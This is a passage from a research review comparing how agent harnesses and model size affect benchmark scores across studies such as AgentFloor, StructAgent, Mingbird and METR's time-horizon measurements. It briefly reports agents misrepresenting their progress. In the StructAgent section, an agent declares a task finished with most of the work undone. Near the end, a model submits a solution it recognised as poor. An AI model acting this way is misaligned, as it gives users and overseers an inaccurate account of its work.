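*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared GPT-5 with 16 open-weight models of 0.27 to 32 billion parameters on 30 tasks. The models used eight simple tools to look up records in an invented database, compare them, check constraints and submit a decision. The tasks form six tiers of five, and each tier adds a new difficulty.

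The main comparison was between GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 4 26B, the open-weight model with the highest overall score. The researchers set a ten-point margin in advance. Differences in the table are Gemma's score minus GPT-5's.

| Tier | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 | 95% interval for the difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, no tools | 100% | 80.0% | +9 to +33 | Gemma better |
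| One tool call | 100% | 97.8% | 0 to +7 | Equivalent |
| Two calls, the second using the first's result | 73.3% | 82.2% | −24 to +7 | Inconclusive |
| Choosing a path based on a result | 53.3% | 51.1% | −13 to +18 | Inconclusive |
| Combining sources that conflict | 40.0% | 42.2% | −20 to +16 | Inconclusive |
| Long-horizon planning | 0.0% | 10.2% | −18 to −2 | GPT-5 better |
| All tasks | 60.0% | 59.6% | −5 to +6 | Equivalent |

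Finding no significant difference between two models doesn't establish that they match, as the three inconclusive tiers show. On tasks with two linked calls, the difference isn't statistically significant, but Gemma could still be as much as 24 points worse. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore don't claim equivalence on any of the three tiers.

The overall tie also comes from differences that cancel out. All nine of GPT-5's failures on the no-tool tier came from one incident-summary task, where it used technical wording that the scoring program didn't recognize. Without that task, Gemma would trail by about three points overall, which would probably still pass the ten-point test.

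The intervals are probably too narrow as a guide to new tasks. The overall comparison has 270 pairs of runs, but they come from only 30 tasks, each attempted three times in each of three wordings. Nine attempts at one task give less information about other tasks than one attempt at each of nine tasks would.

Gemma matched GPT-5 in this comparison without any added structure. Both models worked in the same simple loop, with the same instructions and tools. If the researchers had given Gemma a plan and compared it with plain GPT-5, they might have credited the plan for the match, even though Gemma didn't need it. A study testing whether structure lets a small model match a large one therefore has to report how both models do without it.

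### Where the parity ended

The long-horizon tier is the most relevant to the size claim. Its tasks take about 8 to 12 tool calls, and the agent has to respect the same constraints throughout. Gemma completed none of them, GPT-5 completed about 10%, and Ministral 3 8B completed 16%. However, this result does not rule out that Ministral is more than ten points worse than GPT-5.

Gemma and GPT-5 failed in different ways. Gemma ran out of steps in 41% of its runs on this tier and called nonexistent tools in another 36%. GPT-5 never called a nonexistent tool, but it gave up after at least two successful calls in 39% of its runs, and in 24% it planned but did hardly anything.

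Karmakar and Chatterjee also tried a prompt that told models to plan first, then carry out the plan, then submit. It lowered the overall scores of all four models they tested:

| Model | Change with the plan-first prompt |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | −5 points |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking off | −6 points |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | −14 points |
| Ministral 3 8B | −33 points |

Ministral often followed the instruction not to call tools while planning, then wrote an answer and stopped without carrying anything out. The prompt provided only weak structure, because the harness didn't store the plan or move the model on to the next phase. A harness that did so might have prevented this failure.

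A much narrower instruction helped Ministral on one long task. The model had been making the right calls but giving its answer as text instead of submitting it. When the prompt said that it must call the submission tool, its successes rose from none of five to all five. The same instruction did not help four other models, which had made mistakes before the submission step.

Gemma has a stronger case for matching GPT-5 when the measure is value for money. Gemma cost about $0.0022 per passed task on a Mac priced at 50 cents an hour, and about $0.011 on a rented cloud processor. GPT-5 cost $0.0327 at list prices. Because the two models succeeded equally often overall, Gemma would still be cheaper if the same cost were added for each failure.

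Including the cost of failed attempts could reverse the order for a weaker model. Granite 4 3B passed only 40% of tasks, but at $0.00046 per passed task it looks 71 times cheaper than GPT-5. By the formula above, that advantage disappears once a failed attempt costs about four cents to detect and undo, which is less than the cost of a few seconds of an employee's time. On the long-horizon tier, Gemma never succeeded, so the formula gives no finite price.

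In the study, parameter count was also an unreliable guide to ability. Ministral 3 14B passed 19% of all tasks, while the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family passed 55%. In PlanBench-XL, by contrast, larger models did better within each family. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's size, so the study's main comparison, between an open model and a leading commercial one, doesn't compare two known sizes.

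### Shop rules as state machines

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) made an early and strong form of the size claim in *The Art of Tool Interface Design*. They wrote that their system, Thinker, "effectively closes the gap in reasoning capabilities" between Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o by adding structure. They tested it on the retail cases of τ-bench (the predecessor of τ²-Bench), in which an agent helps simulated customers change, return or cancel orders.

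In Thinker, programmers write the shop's rules as state machines, and the model calls these as tools. When the agent first asks to change an order, the tool only checks the request and returns a message asking the customer to confirm. It makes the change after the customer agrees. The harness can also hide every other tool until the customer has proved who they are.

Thinker also hands product searches to a separate model call. That call turns a request such as "most expensive, size 9" into a database filter, and ordinary code finds the product. Finally, the harness removes old tool results that the agent no longer needs. These are the average success rates over five runs:

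| Model | Plain agent | Thinker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 71.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.6% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4o | 68.3% | 82.6% |

The gap between Llama 405B and GPT-4o shrank from 18.7 points to 0.7, which is the best evidence of levelling in any of these studies. Based on variation between repeated runs of the same cases, the 90% interval for the remaining difference is roughly −4 to +3 points, so the two models would pass an equivalence test with a five-point margin. The interval doesn't account for variation between cases, so the models could still differ on a new set.

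Thinker's design may also have narrowed the gap between the scores. Llama handled the product searches even when GPT-4o ran the main loop. Those searches and a related tool for finding orders added 10.3 points to Llama 405B's score and 0.1 to GPT-4o's. Wu and colleagues suggest that Llama benefited more because it reasons less well. It's also possible that GPT-4o would have gained more if it had run the searches itself.

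The benchmark may have limited how far apart the models' scores could be. Many of the remaining errors in the Llama runs came from the simulated customer, for example when it left out its preferred payment method. No agent can fix those errors, so they limit the maximum score, and two agents near that maximum will have similar scores.

Llama 405B is hardly a small model, and GPT-4o's size is unknown, so Llama 70B is a better test. With Thinker, it outscored both Llama 405B and GPT-4o without Thinker, which counts as substitution. But it scored 10.6 points lower than Llama 405B when both used Thinker, so Thinker did not make the two Llama models perform equally well.

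### Desktop tasks with checked progress

*StructAgent* applies stricter structure to long desktop tasks. It turns the user's request into a list of requirements, each marked as pending. A planner chooses a subgoal, an actor carries it out, and a verifier looks for evidence in files, spreadsheet cells, web addresses or screenshots. Only the verifier can mark a requirement as met, and it can withdraw that mark if later evidence contradicts it.

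One task asks the agent to fill in the cities where 21 conferences took place. The agent declared the task finished after filling in eight. A final check found the empty cells and kept the task open until the agent filled in all 21. The same model without the structure left most of the cells blank and pasted a search query into one.

The developers tested three models on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks that a program scores. They also ran the two Qwen models in three harnesses by other teams:

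| Harness | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Gap between them | MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 31.6% | 4.6 | 75.2% |
| Agent S3 | 40.8% | 60.2% | 19.4 | – |
| OS-Symphony | 43.3% | 52.8% | 9.5 | – |
| VLAA-GUI | 40.2% | 48.2% | 8.0 | – |
| StructAgent | 46.9% | 62.2% | 15.3 | 78.9% |

With StructAgent, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen beat the plain 27-billion-parameter one by 15 points. This counts as substitution, and the difference is too large to explain easily by chance. But none of the four harnesses achieved levelling, because each widened the gap between the two Qwen models. A more capable model may make better use of the records, checks and feedback that a harness provides.

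The comparison with MiniMax-M3, a much stronger model, is less discouraging. StructAgent cut the 27B model's deficit from 43.6 points to 16.7, because it added only 3.7 points to M3's score. M3 was already completing three-quarters of the tasks and had less room to improve. Even so, the 27B model with StructAgent scored 13 points below M3 without it.

Each score comes from a single run. With about 350 tasks, the difference between two scores has a margin of error of around seven points, or somewhat less because the systems attempted the same tasks. StructAgent's two-point lead over Agent S3 with the 27B model is therefore too small to distinguish from chance. A harness without StructAgent's verified record of progress already produced most of the 27B model's improvement.

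### How much of StructAgent is structure?

StructAgent also gives the model tools to read and edit spreadsheets, documents and slides by command, while the plain model has to click through menus. It adds advice that the developers drew from earlier runs on other tasks, including common plans, useful shortcuts and ways to check results.

The largest gains came on tasks where those commands apply. The 9B model's score on spreadsheet tasks rose from 8.5% to 59.6%, and the 27B model's rose from 15.2% to 76.6%. On tasks that involve several programs, where an agent has the most progress to keep track of, the 9B model improved only from 17.7% to 27.5%, while OS-Symphony scored 32.6% with the same model. With the 27B model, Agent S3 scored 54.0% on these tasks and StructAgent scored 44.5%.

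This pattern suggests that a good part of the overall gain came from better tools for office programs. The developers didn't test the verified record without the tools and the advice, so they didn't measure its separate contribution.

The two Qwen models were closer on Mind2Web's web tasks, where the 9B model scored 47.3% with StructAgent and the 27B model scored 52.3%. The study doesn't report scores without StructAgent for those tasks, so it doesn't show whether StructAgent narrowed the gap.

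### Which plain score to use

The claim that a structured 9B model beats a plain 27B model also depends on the plain model's score. Qwen, the Alibaba team that made both models, reports 56.2% for the plain 27B model on OSWorld-Verified, far above the 31.6% in StructAgent's test. Mirai, which offers a compressed version of the 9B model, published a copy of Qwen's results that lists the plain 9B model at 41.8%, compared with 27.0% in StructAgent's test.

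| Source of the plain scores | Plain 9B | Plain 27B | Gap without structure | 9B with StructAgent against plain 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StructAgent's own runs | 27.0% | 31.6% | 4.6 | 15.3 points ahead |
| Qwen's figures | 41.8% | 56.2% | 14.4 | 9.3 points behind |

With Qwen's figures, the 9B model no longer beats the 27B model. StructAgent's gains shrink to 5.1 points for the 9B model and 6.0 for the 27B model, and the gap between the two hardly changes, from 14.4 points without StructAgent to 15.3 with it.

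Neither set of plain scores is clearly the right one. StructAgent's developers ran all their systems with the same scoring program and a limit of 100 steps, which makes their comparison fairer. Qwen may have used an agent program that suits its models better. On Qwen's model page, a user reports scoring well below the 9B result when trying to reproduce it with a limit of 15 steps, and asks the team for its settings. A low step limit can't explain StructAgent's low baselines, since those runs allowed 100 steps, but the plain scores evidently depend a lot on the set-up. If a better set-up alone would bring the plain 27B model to 56%, most of its apparent gain from StructAgent doesn't come from structure.

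The larger model in such comparisons also keeps changing. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, from a single run in August without a specialized harness. The 27B model with StructAgent scores almost 24 points lower.

### A million correct moves

Structure has the best chance of replacing ability when each step is tiny and the harness can supply exactly the information the model needs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) takes this to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 1,048,575 moves for 20 discs.

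The system, called MAKER, gives each move to a separate agent. That agent receives only the overall strategy and the current position of the discs, and returns one move and the resulting position. The harness applies error correction at every step. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

Error correction is essential at that length. By the horizon formula, even a 50% chance of a perfect run requires an error rate below one in 1.5 million moves. A less reliable model can still succeed if it makes several attempts at each move. Suppose a model gets 1% of moves wrong and the harness takes the majority answer from seven independent attempts. The majority would be wrong about once in three million moves, and the system would solve the whole puzzle about 70% of the time. This depends on the errors being independent. If the model makes the same mistake every time it sees a certain position,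 more attempts won't help.

MAKER shows that a model far too unreliable to finish a long task alone can finish it inside the right harness. Small models could benefit especially, since extra attempts may cost less than a better model. MAKER is also the clearest case for the bottleneck claim, because the harness carries the state from step to step, so no agent has to remember earlier moves.

But the researchers supplied the strategy, the position of the discs shows everything relevant about the past, and a wrong move is easy to define. None of this holds for an agent deciding which of Carla's flights to buy. *LEAD* (2026) uses the same one-move-at-a-time method as a baseline, but it also uses puzzles with a known solution method: the Towers of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places.

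### Structure or training?

Small models that do well inside a structured harness have sometimes had special training for it. *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (Zhou, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference this training makes. In its task, the model receives a request and must pick the right set of tools from a catalogue of 1,419. The workflow is fixed: the model splits the request into parts, a keyword search is run for each part, and the model chooses one tool from each search's results. An answer counts as correct only if it contains every required tool and no others.

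| Model and method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (402B), searching freely | 30.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, fixed workflow | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, fixed workflow, no special training | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, fixed workflow, trained for it | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fixed workflow, trained for it | 37.6% |

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a structured workflow, beat Maverick, a model 50 times its size, but only after training. Before training, Qwen scored lower with the workflow than Maverick did when searching freely. Training doubled Qwen's score in the same workflow. Maverick did worse with the workflow, scoring a third of what it achieved by searching freely.

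In the first stage of training, the Qwen models learned from example answers, with reasoning, that Maverick had written with access to the correct tools. In the second, they were rewarded for good plans and correct choices in their own attempts. Either stage alone brought the 8B model to about 36%. Zhou and colleagues didn't train a large model in the same way, so the results don't show that size stops mattering after training. They also didn't train Qwen to search freely, which would have shown whether the workflow helps a trained model.

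Without further training, the trained 8B model also did better than Maverick on three other tool catalogues. On a fourth, TaskBench, Maverick scored 80.6% by searching freely and the small model 72.8%. The researchers think splitting up a request takes some knowledge of the subject, which the small model had learned for a different catalogue. The workflow also assumes that no part of a request needs the result of another, so it avoids the dependent steps that make agent tasks long.

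In *Planner-R1*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in the same way, using reinforcement learning on 180 trip-planning requests, and tested them on 1,000 others. The agents used seven tools to find flights, hotels, restaurants and so on, and every itinerary had to satisfy the user's requirements and common sense. They worked in an ordinary loop without a structured plan, so any gain came from training.

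Before training, the 8B model never produced a fully acceptable trip and the 32B model did so 0.6% of the time. After training, their best average scores were 56.4% and 56.9%, compared with 21.2% for GPT-5 without special training. Zhu and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between the trained models.

This comparison doesn't test for equivalence, and the shorter training runs show why that matters. After 500 steps with the same rewards, the 8B model scored 39.9% and the 32B model 42.3%, averaged over five runs each. Given the combined uncertainty in these averages, the 8B model could be anywhere from about 11 points worse to 7 points better. The 32B model also did best with a different reward schedule, scoring 47.0%.

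The small model also needed more detailed feedback. When the researchers rewarded only fully acceptable trips, all five runs of the 8B model ended at 0%, while the 32B model still averaged 44.3%. With partial credit for each requirement, the 8B model needed about 3.5 times less computation than the 32B model to reach the same performance. This supports treating the two models as equal in value, at least on training cost.

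Training on travel planning brought the 8B model nearly level with the 32B model on that task, but did not make it as capable in general. On the retail customer service cases of τ-bench, which neither model had trained on, the 8B model improved from 9.5% to 15.1% and the 32B model from 28.0% to 33.9%, so the gap between them barely changed, from 18.5 points to 18.8.

Training can also outperform structure on the same kind of task. Featherless' *ScaleCUA-qwen3.5-osworld* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3.5 that reached 68.7% on OSWorld after reinforcement learning on desktop tasks. StructAgent brought a model of that size to 46.9% on the verified version of the benchmark without further training.

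For travel planning, Zhu and colleagues point to a system by Hao and colleagues in which a language model translates the request into formal constraints and leaves the planning to a solver. It planned 93.9% of trips correctly, far more than either trained model. This works because dates, prices and opening hours can be written as formal constraints, so the model only has to translate the request correctly.

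## Whether structure helps less as models improve

StructAgent raised its strongest model's score by 3.7 points, far less than it raised the score of either Qwen model. In *LUMINA*, accurate state summaries helped the larger models more than the smaller ones. These results give conflicting evidence on whether a harness that helps today's models will still help better ones.

### Two predictions that can both come true

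If structure does something that a better model would do for itself, it should help less as models improve. Code that adds up the Lisbon receipts does not help a model that always gets the sum right. Developers are also training models to do more of what harnesses used to do. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe this shift for planning, checking and error recovery in their survey of the field, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, but they expect it to change the harness's job, not remove it.

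The opposite prediction is that structure helps more as models improve, because better models make better use of it. Suppose the harness reports that Carla's connection leaves Madrid before she lands there. A weak model may ignore the report or book the same two flights again, while a strong one looks for another route.

Both effects can operate at once. As a rough model, let $r$ be the share of tasks that a model fails alone but could complete with the harness's help, and let $u$ be the chance that it makes proper use of that help. If the harness never turns a success into a failure, then

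$$\text{gain} = r \times u$$

Better models should have a lower $r$ and a higher $u$. Here are some invented numbers:

| Model | Failures the harness could fix ($r$) | Chance of using the help ($u$) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 10% | 8 points |
| Medium | 50% | 60% | 30 points |
| Strong | 15% | 90% | 13.5 points |

The gain from structure rises and then falls as models get stronger. A researcher who tested only the weak and medium models would conclude that structure helps stronger models more, while one who tested only the medium and strong models would conclude the opposite.

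### Fixing bugs and writing whole programs

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first used public leaderboard results for SWE-bench Verified to compare mini-SWE-agent, a harness that lets the model run commands and little else, with three more elaborate harnesses running the same Claude models. The table shows how many points each elaborate harness added. The figures in brackets, calculated from those results, show the gain as a share of mini-SWE-agent's failures.

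| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | OpenHands | "Tools" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | +9.6 (20%) | +13.6 (29%) | +10.4 (22%) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | +4.1 (12%) | +5.5 (16%) | +7.5 (21%) |
| Claude 4 Opus | 67.6% | – | – | +5.6 (17%) |

Every gain shrinks as the model improves. This is partly because better models leave fewer failures to fix, but SWE-agent and OpenHands also fixed a much smaller share of the failures with the better model. For the "Tools" harness, the share hardly changed between the two Sonnet models. The models are old. The entries come from a public leaderboard, so their set-ups may differ in ways the table doesn't show.

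Hu and colleagues then ran their own comparison, testing five Qwen and five DeepSeek models, with thinking off, in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a full-featured coding harness. On 300 issues from SWE-bench Pro, another set of real software problems, the weakest Qwen model solved about 18 more issues in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, and the strongest solved eight more. This ten-issue drop in OpenCode's advantage could be chance, but it is in the same direction as the leaderboard results.

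Among the DeepSeek models, the benefit from OpenCode rose and then fell as the models got stronger, as in the invented table. OpenCode barely helped DeepSeek-R1, which averaged only nine steps per issue with it. It helped the mid-range models more, but the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gained only two issues.

The result was different on two less familiar kinds of work, where stronger models gained from OpenCode and weaker ones gained little or nothing. In ProgramBench, the agent writes a whole program from scratch that has to behave like a reference program. In GitTaskBench, it uses existing code to carry out a more open-ended task. Across all 200 ProgramBench tasks, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's average score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5.

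OpenCode made very little difference for these same two models on bug fixes. Their ability was the same in both tests, so the task must explain the different results. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained recent models specifically on SWE-bench-style problems, which follow a fairly fixed routine. If so, the gain from a harness has shrunk partly because the models are familiar with one kind of task, and a harness may still help strong models with work that is new to them.

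### Which parts helped the strongest models

Hu and colleagues added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and reran the two strongest models on ProgramBench to see where the gains came from.

| Part added | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading and editing files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Helpers for studying, testing and reviewing the program | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Compression of the history | −4.9 | −3.9 |
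| All parts together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

A to-do list, the closest thing to a structured plan, brought only small gains. The model wrote the list, the harness checked its format and kept it in the prompt, and reminders appeared if the model left it unchanged for several rounds. General-purpose helpers, with roles such as "architecture design", made both models perform worse.

The agents did worse with compression, which is evidence against the idea that a shorter history is better in itself. Hu and colleagues think compression removed requirements and debugging details that the agents needed later. The agents also stopped much sooner, with Qwen's average run falling from 104 steps to 62 and DeepSeek's from 142 to 54. The compressed history may have made an unfinished program look finished, in which case the harness caused a state error.

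On one task, an agent in mini-SWE-agent ran the reference program 133 times to see what it did and then passed 25% of the tests. With the combined system, it ran the program 43 times and passed 68%. On another task, the agent in mini-SWE-agent ran the program only three times before it started writing. The combined system increased that to 45 and raised the result from 62% to 75%. Much of the benefit seems to come from helping the agent decide how much to find out first, which is closer to planning than to keeping records, and not just from extra effort.

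### Models that fit on a laptop

If structure replaces ability, the effect should be easiest to see in very small models. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) describe a harness of the same name, built for models with one to nine billion parameters. They compared it with three other harnesses, using four models and 18 tasks, for a total of 288 runs. Each task ends in files that a program can check, such as a cleaned dataset or a report.

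On a scale from 0 to 1, Mingbird led the best of the other three harnesses by 0.55 with a 2-billion-parameter model, 0.07 with a 4B model, 0.13 with a 12B model and 0.05 with a 35B model. The 2B model scored 0.82 in Mingbird, higher than the 35B model in goose (0.68) but lower than the 35B model in OpenCode (0.90).

The shrinking lead looks like good evidence that structure matters less for larger models. But there was only one model of each size, and the models came from different families. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026), the same researchers tested the trend more carefully and found that they couldn't establish it. They ran five harnesses on 18 new tasks with models of 0.75, 1.9, 3.7 and 4.7 billion parameters, usually once per task. These are three ways of measuring how much the harness mattered:

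| Model size | Mingbird's lead over the best rival | Mingbird's lead over goose | Best harness minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75B | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 1.9B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 3.7B | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| 4.7B | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.78 |

The lead over the best rival shrinks as models grow, so by that measure harnesses matter less. The gap between the best and worst harnesses widens slightly, but that trend is too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

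Wang and Huang trace the disagreement to features of the test. The worst harness, mini-SWE-agent, mostly scored near zero because small models couldn't produce replies in the format it required, so the gap between best and worst widened as the others improved. At 4.7B, Mingbird and goose both got full marks on eight tasks, which left less room for a lead. The 3.7B model came from a different family, so its odd results may have nothing to do with size. Other researchers also disagree about whether the harness matters less as models improve. Wang and Huang cite a study by Starace, who tested three harnesses with five models on GAIA. Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on the harness, but found that the most capable model gained the most on the harder questions.

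### What the small models were missing

Mingbird is designed mainly to stop an agent from ending a task before it is finished. When the model reports that it is done, the harness checks that the files exist, the tests pass and the steps of the plan are complete, and keeps the agent running if they aren't. In the earlier study, Wang and Huang switched off four of these checks for the 2B model and repeated every task three times. The average score fell by 0.11, or by 0.15 when they also switched off a reminder about the to-do list. Prompting the model to check its own work did not close the gap between Mingbird and the other harnesses.

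In the later study, switching off all six checks lowered the score by 0.08 at 0.75B, by 0.12 at 1.9B and by almost nothing at the two larger sizes. None of these differences was statistically significant. Wang and Huang conclude that the checks don't explain Mingbird's lead, but the loss at 1.9B is about what would be expected from the earlier study. With one run per task, the later test was too noisy to confirm a loss of that size. At 4.7B the estimate is much more precise and rules out a loss as large as 0.11. But the model scored 0.98 at that size with or without the checks, so the tasks may have been too easy to need them.

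A much simpler rule in Mingbird, which blocks a tool call when the model has repeated it too many times in a row, made a bigger difference. Without this rule, the 0.75B model's average score fell by 0.41, and on eight of the 18 tasks it produced none of the required files, although it had produced some with the rule on. Scores at this size vary a lot between identical runs, so the 0.41 is a rough estimate. The eight tasks are better evidence, because there was no task where the model produced required files only with the rule off.

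In another harness, the same model tried to list a folder with a command that the computer rejected. It made 274 folder-listing calls, 273 of them identical. Each error message went into the history until the context window was full and the run stopped with nothing written. The prompt contained all the evidence that the command didn't work, so the model had the state but failed to act on it. A rule that counts repeated calls replaces very basic judgement. Most larger models would presumably stop repeating the call sooner, but Wang and Huang tested the rule on its own only at 0.75B.

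Despite its title, *It's Not the Size* (Cho, 2026) can't separate the effects of model size and harness design, because its three models all have two or three billion parameters. Cho gave them 21 short text tasks in three ways: as a plain prompt, with tags marking the start of the task and the place for the answer, and in a four-stage pipeline that planned, executed, checked and retried. One person scored a single run of each task.

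| Model | Plain prompt | Tags only | Four-stage pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 16 | 15 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 | 17 | 16 |

The model with the lowest score without the pipeline gained the most from it, and Qwen, which had the highest, got worse. This fits the prediction that structure helps less as models improve, if they are ranked by ability rather than size, but Qwen could have gained only one task. The gains also didn't always come from the structure. Llama mostly failed by ignoring the required format, and a few tags fixed that just as well as the whole pipeline did. Gemma improved mainly because the pipeline retried three tasks that had run out of time.

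### A route-finding problem that a model can't solve alone

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why even a simple harness can add so much. Suppose a model can only tell whether there is a direct flight from one airport to another. A harness can use it to find out whether any chain of flights takes Carla from her home airport to Lisbon. The harness starts a list with her home airport, asks the model whether there is a direct flight from there to each of the other airports, and adds those that have one. It does the same for each new airport on the list until Lisbon appears or nothing is left to check. With $N$ airports, this takes at most $N^2$ questions. The harness needs to remember only which airports it has reached and which of those it has checked.

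Their theorem says that a model of a certain kind can't do the whole job by itself on every possible map. The model must have a fixed number of layers and very little space to write out its reasoning, at most about $c\log_2 n$ symbols for an input of length $n$, where $c$ is a constant. If the alphabet has $k$ symbols, the number of different things it could write is

$$k^{\,c\log_2 n} = n^{\,c\log_2 k}$$

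The number of possibilities grows only as a power of $n$, so a circuit of reasonable size can check them all in parallel with just two extra layers. Short reasoning therefore doesn't let a model do anything a shallow circuit couldn't. If a model with short reasoning could find routes, then shallow circuits, which form the class TC⁰, could find them too. But route-finding is at least as hard as every problem in NL, the class of problems a machine can solve with very little memory if it may guess. All of NL would then lie inside TC⁰. The theorem has to assume that this is false, as most computer scientists believe.

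In this example, the harness provides a list and a rule for extending it. The result supports the bottleneck claim in principle, because keeping a simple record outside the model can let it solve a hard problem through a series of easy answers. The result applies less clearly to current models. For an input of a million symbols, $\log_2 n$ is only about 20, and a thinking model can write thousands of words. With enough written reasoning, a model can keep the list itself.

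Gai and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to do without its harness. They recorded a tiny model working on tasks inside a harness that searched for solutions, then trained a second model, the student, to reproduce those runs without the harness. The tasks were to write correctly nested brackets and to solve small Sokoban puzzles. A student of the same size as the original model never did as well as the original with its harness, even when the researchers changed the training. They then trained students of 12 sizes, from 0.1 to 11.5 million parameters. The gap closed as the students grew, and the largest ones did better than the original model with its harness.

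Longer reasoning had a similar effect. In a 20-step arithmetic task, models that had learned to write out only the early steps did far worse without a harness than with one. Models that wrote out at least 19 of the steps did equally well with or without one.

The researchers repeated the student experiment with Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics. The model alone solved about 31% of the problems. With the harness, it wrote 64 solutions and then combined them in stages, using 85 calls in total, and its score rose to 43.6%. A student of the same size reached about 36%, while a 4-billion-parameter student matched and then passed the score of the smaller model with its harness.

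This supports the idea that size and structure can replace each other, at least on these tasks. The larger student may have done well partly because it was already better at mathematics, so its score doesn't prove that it had learned the harness's method. It might also still gain from a harness of its own, even though it caught up with a smaller model in one. Gai and colleagues put QED-Nano, a strong 4-billion-parameter model specially trained in mathematical proofs, into the same kind of harness. They found no clear gain with up to seven calls, but did find one with a much larger tree of calls.

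### The case that the harness matters more than the model

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the harness will still matter as models improve. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but in their view the response to a mistake depends on the harness detecting it and informing the model. They add that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved, and that the developers of Claude Code have redesigned its parts instead of removing them.

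The claim about mistakes seems too strong. In the simplest agent loop, the harness only passes on an error message, and the model decides how to respond. A better model can therefore recover from more errors in the same harness, as long as it receives the message.

Their main thesis, which they call the Binding Constraint Thesis, is more limited. They argue that on long tasks, the choice of harness often changes scores at least as much as the choice between leading models of similar ability. They tested this with three models, three harnesses and 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, averaging two runs.

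| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The improved one shortened the context and retried failed calls. The full one also checked for repeated actions and contradictions, and could return to an earlier state. Moving from the minimal to the full harness raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5 points. The harness accounted for 7.8 times as much of the variance in scores (the average squared distance from the mean) as the model did.

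That ratio depends heavily on what the researchers compared. They picked the three models because a coding leaderboard ranked them close together, and they designed the harnesses to be very different. Without the minimal harness, the ratio falls to about 3.3. Including a much weaker model would have lowered it further, which is why they limit the thesis to similar models. The experiment shows that two companies could easily mistake a better harness for a better model, but not that harness design matters more than progress in models.

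### New models in old harnesses

In the leaderboard results that Hu and colleagues collected, the model and the harness matter about equally. Replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 4 Opus in mini-SWE-agent added 14.8 points, slightly more than the best elaborate harness added to the older model. Across the whole leaderboard, they found a gap of 19.4 points between the best and worst harness for one model, and 22.8 points between Claude models in one harness.

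METR's measurements are clearer evidence that the model matters more than the harness. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent should complete half the time. METR (2026) checked whether its results depended on its own fairly general harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop. Triframe has an adviser suggest a strategy before each step, generates several possible actions and carries out the one that other copies of the model rate highest. METR compared these with Claude Code and Codex, which their developers had tuned for their own models. Both prompt the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

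The specialized harnesses made no significant difference. METR recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the data to judge the uncertainty. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, almost exactly what chance would give. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

METR also noticed a way the to-do list could hurt. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realized at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway instead of starting again. METR suggests the model may have been reluctant to untick items.

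These results suggest that, once a strong model has a reasonable harness, a more elaborate one adds little on tasks like these. They don't mean that harnesses are unimportant, because all four were competent, and METR didn't include one as bare as Zhang and colleagues' minimal harness. Claude Code and Codex also mostly serve people who step in as the agent works, whereas METR's agents worked alone.

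Replacing the model had a much larger effect. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, while Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, had a time horizon of about twelve hours. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR took most of its measurements in ReAct or Triframe at the time, so a new harness probably doesn't explain the increase.

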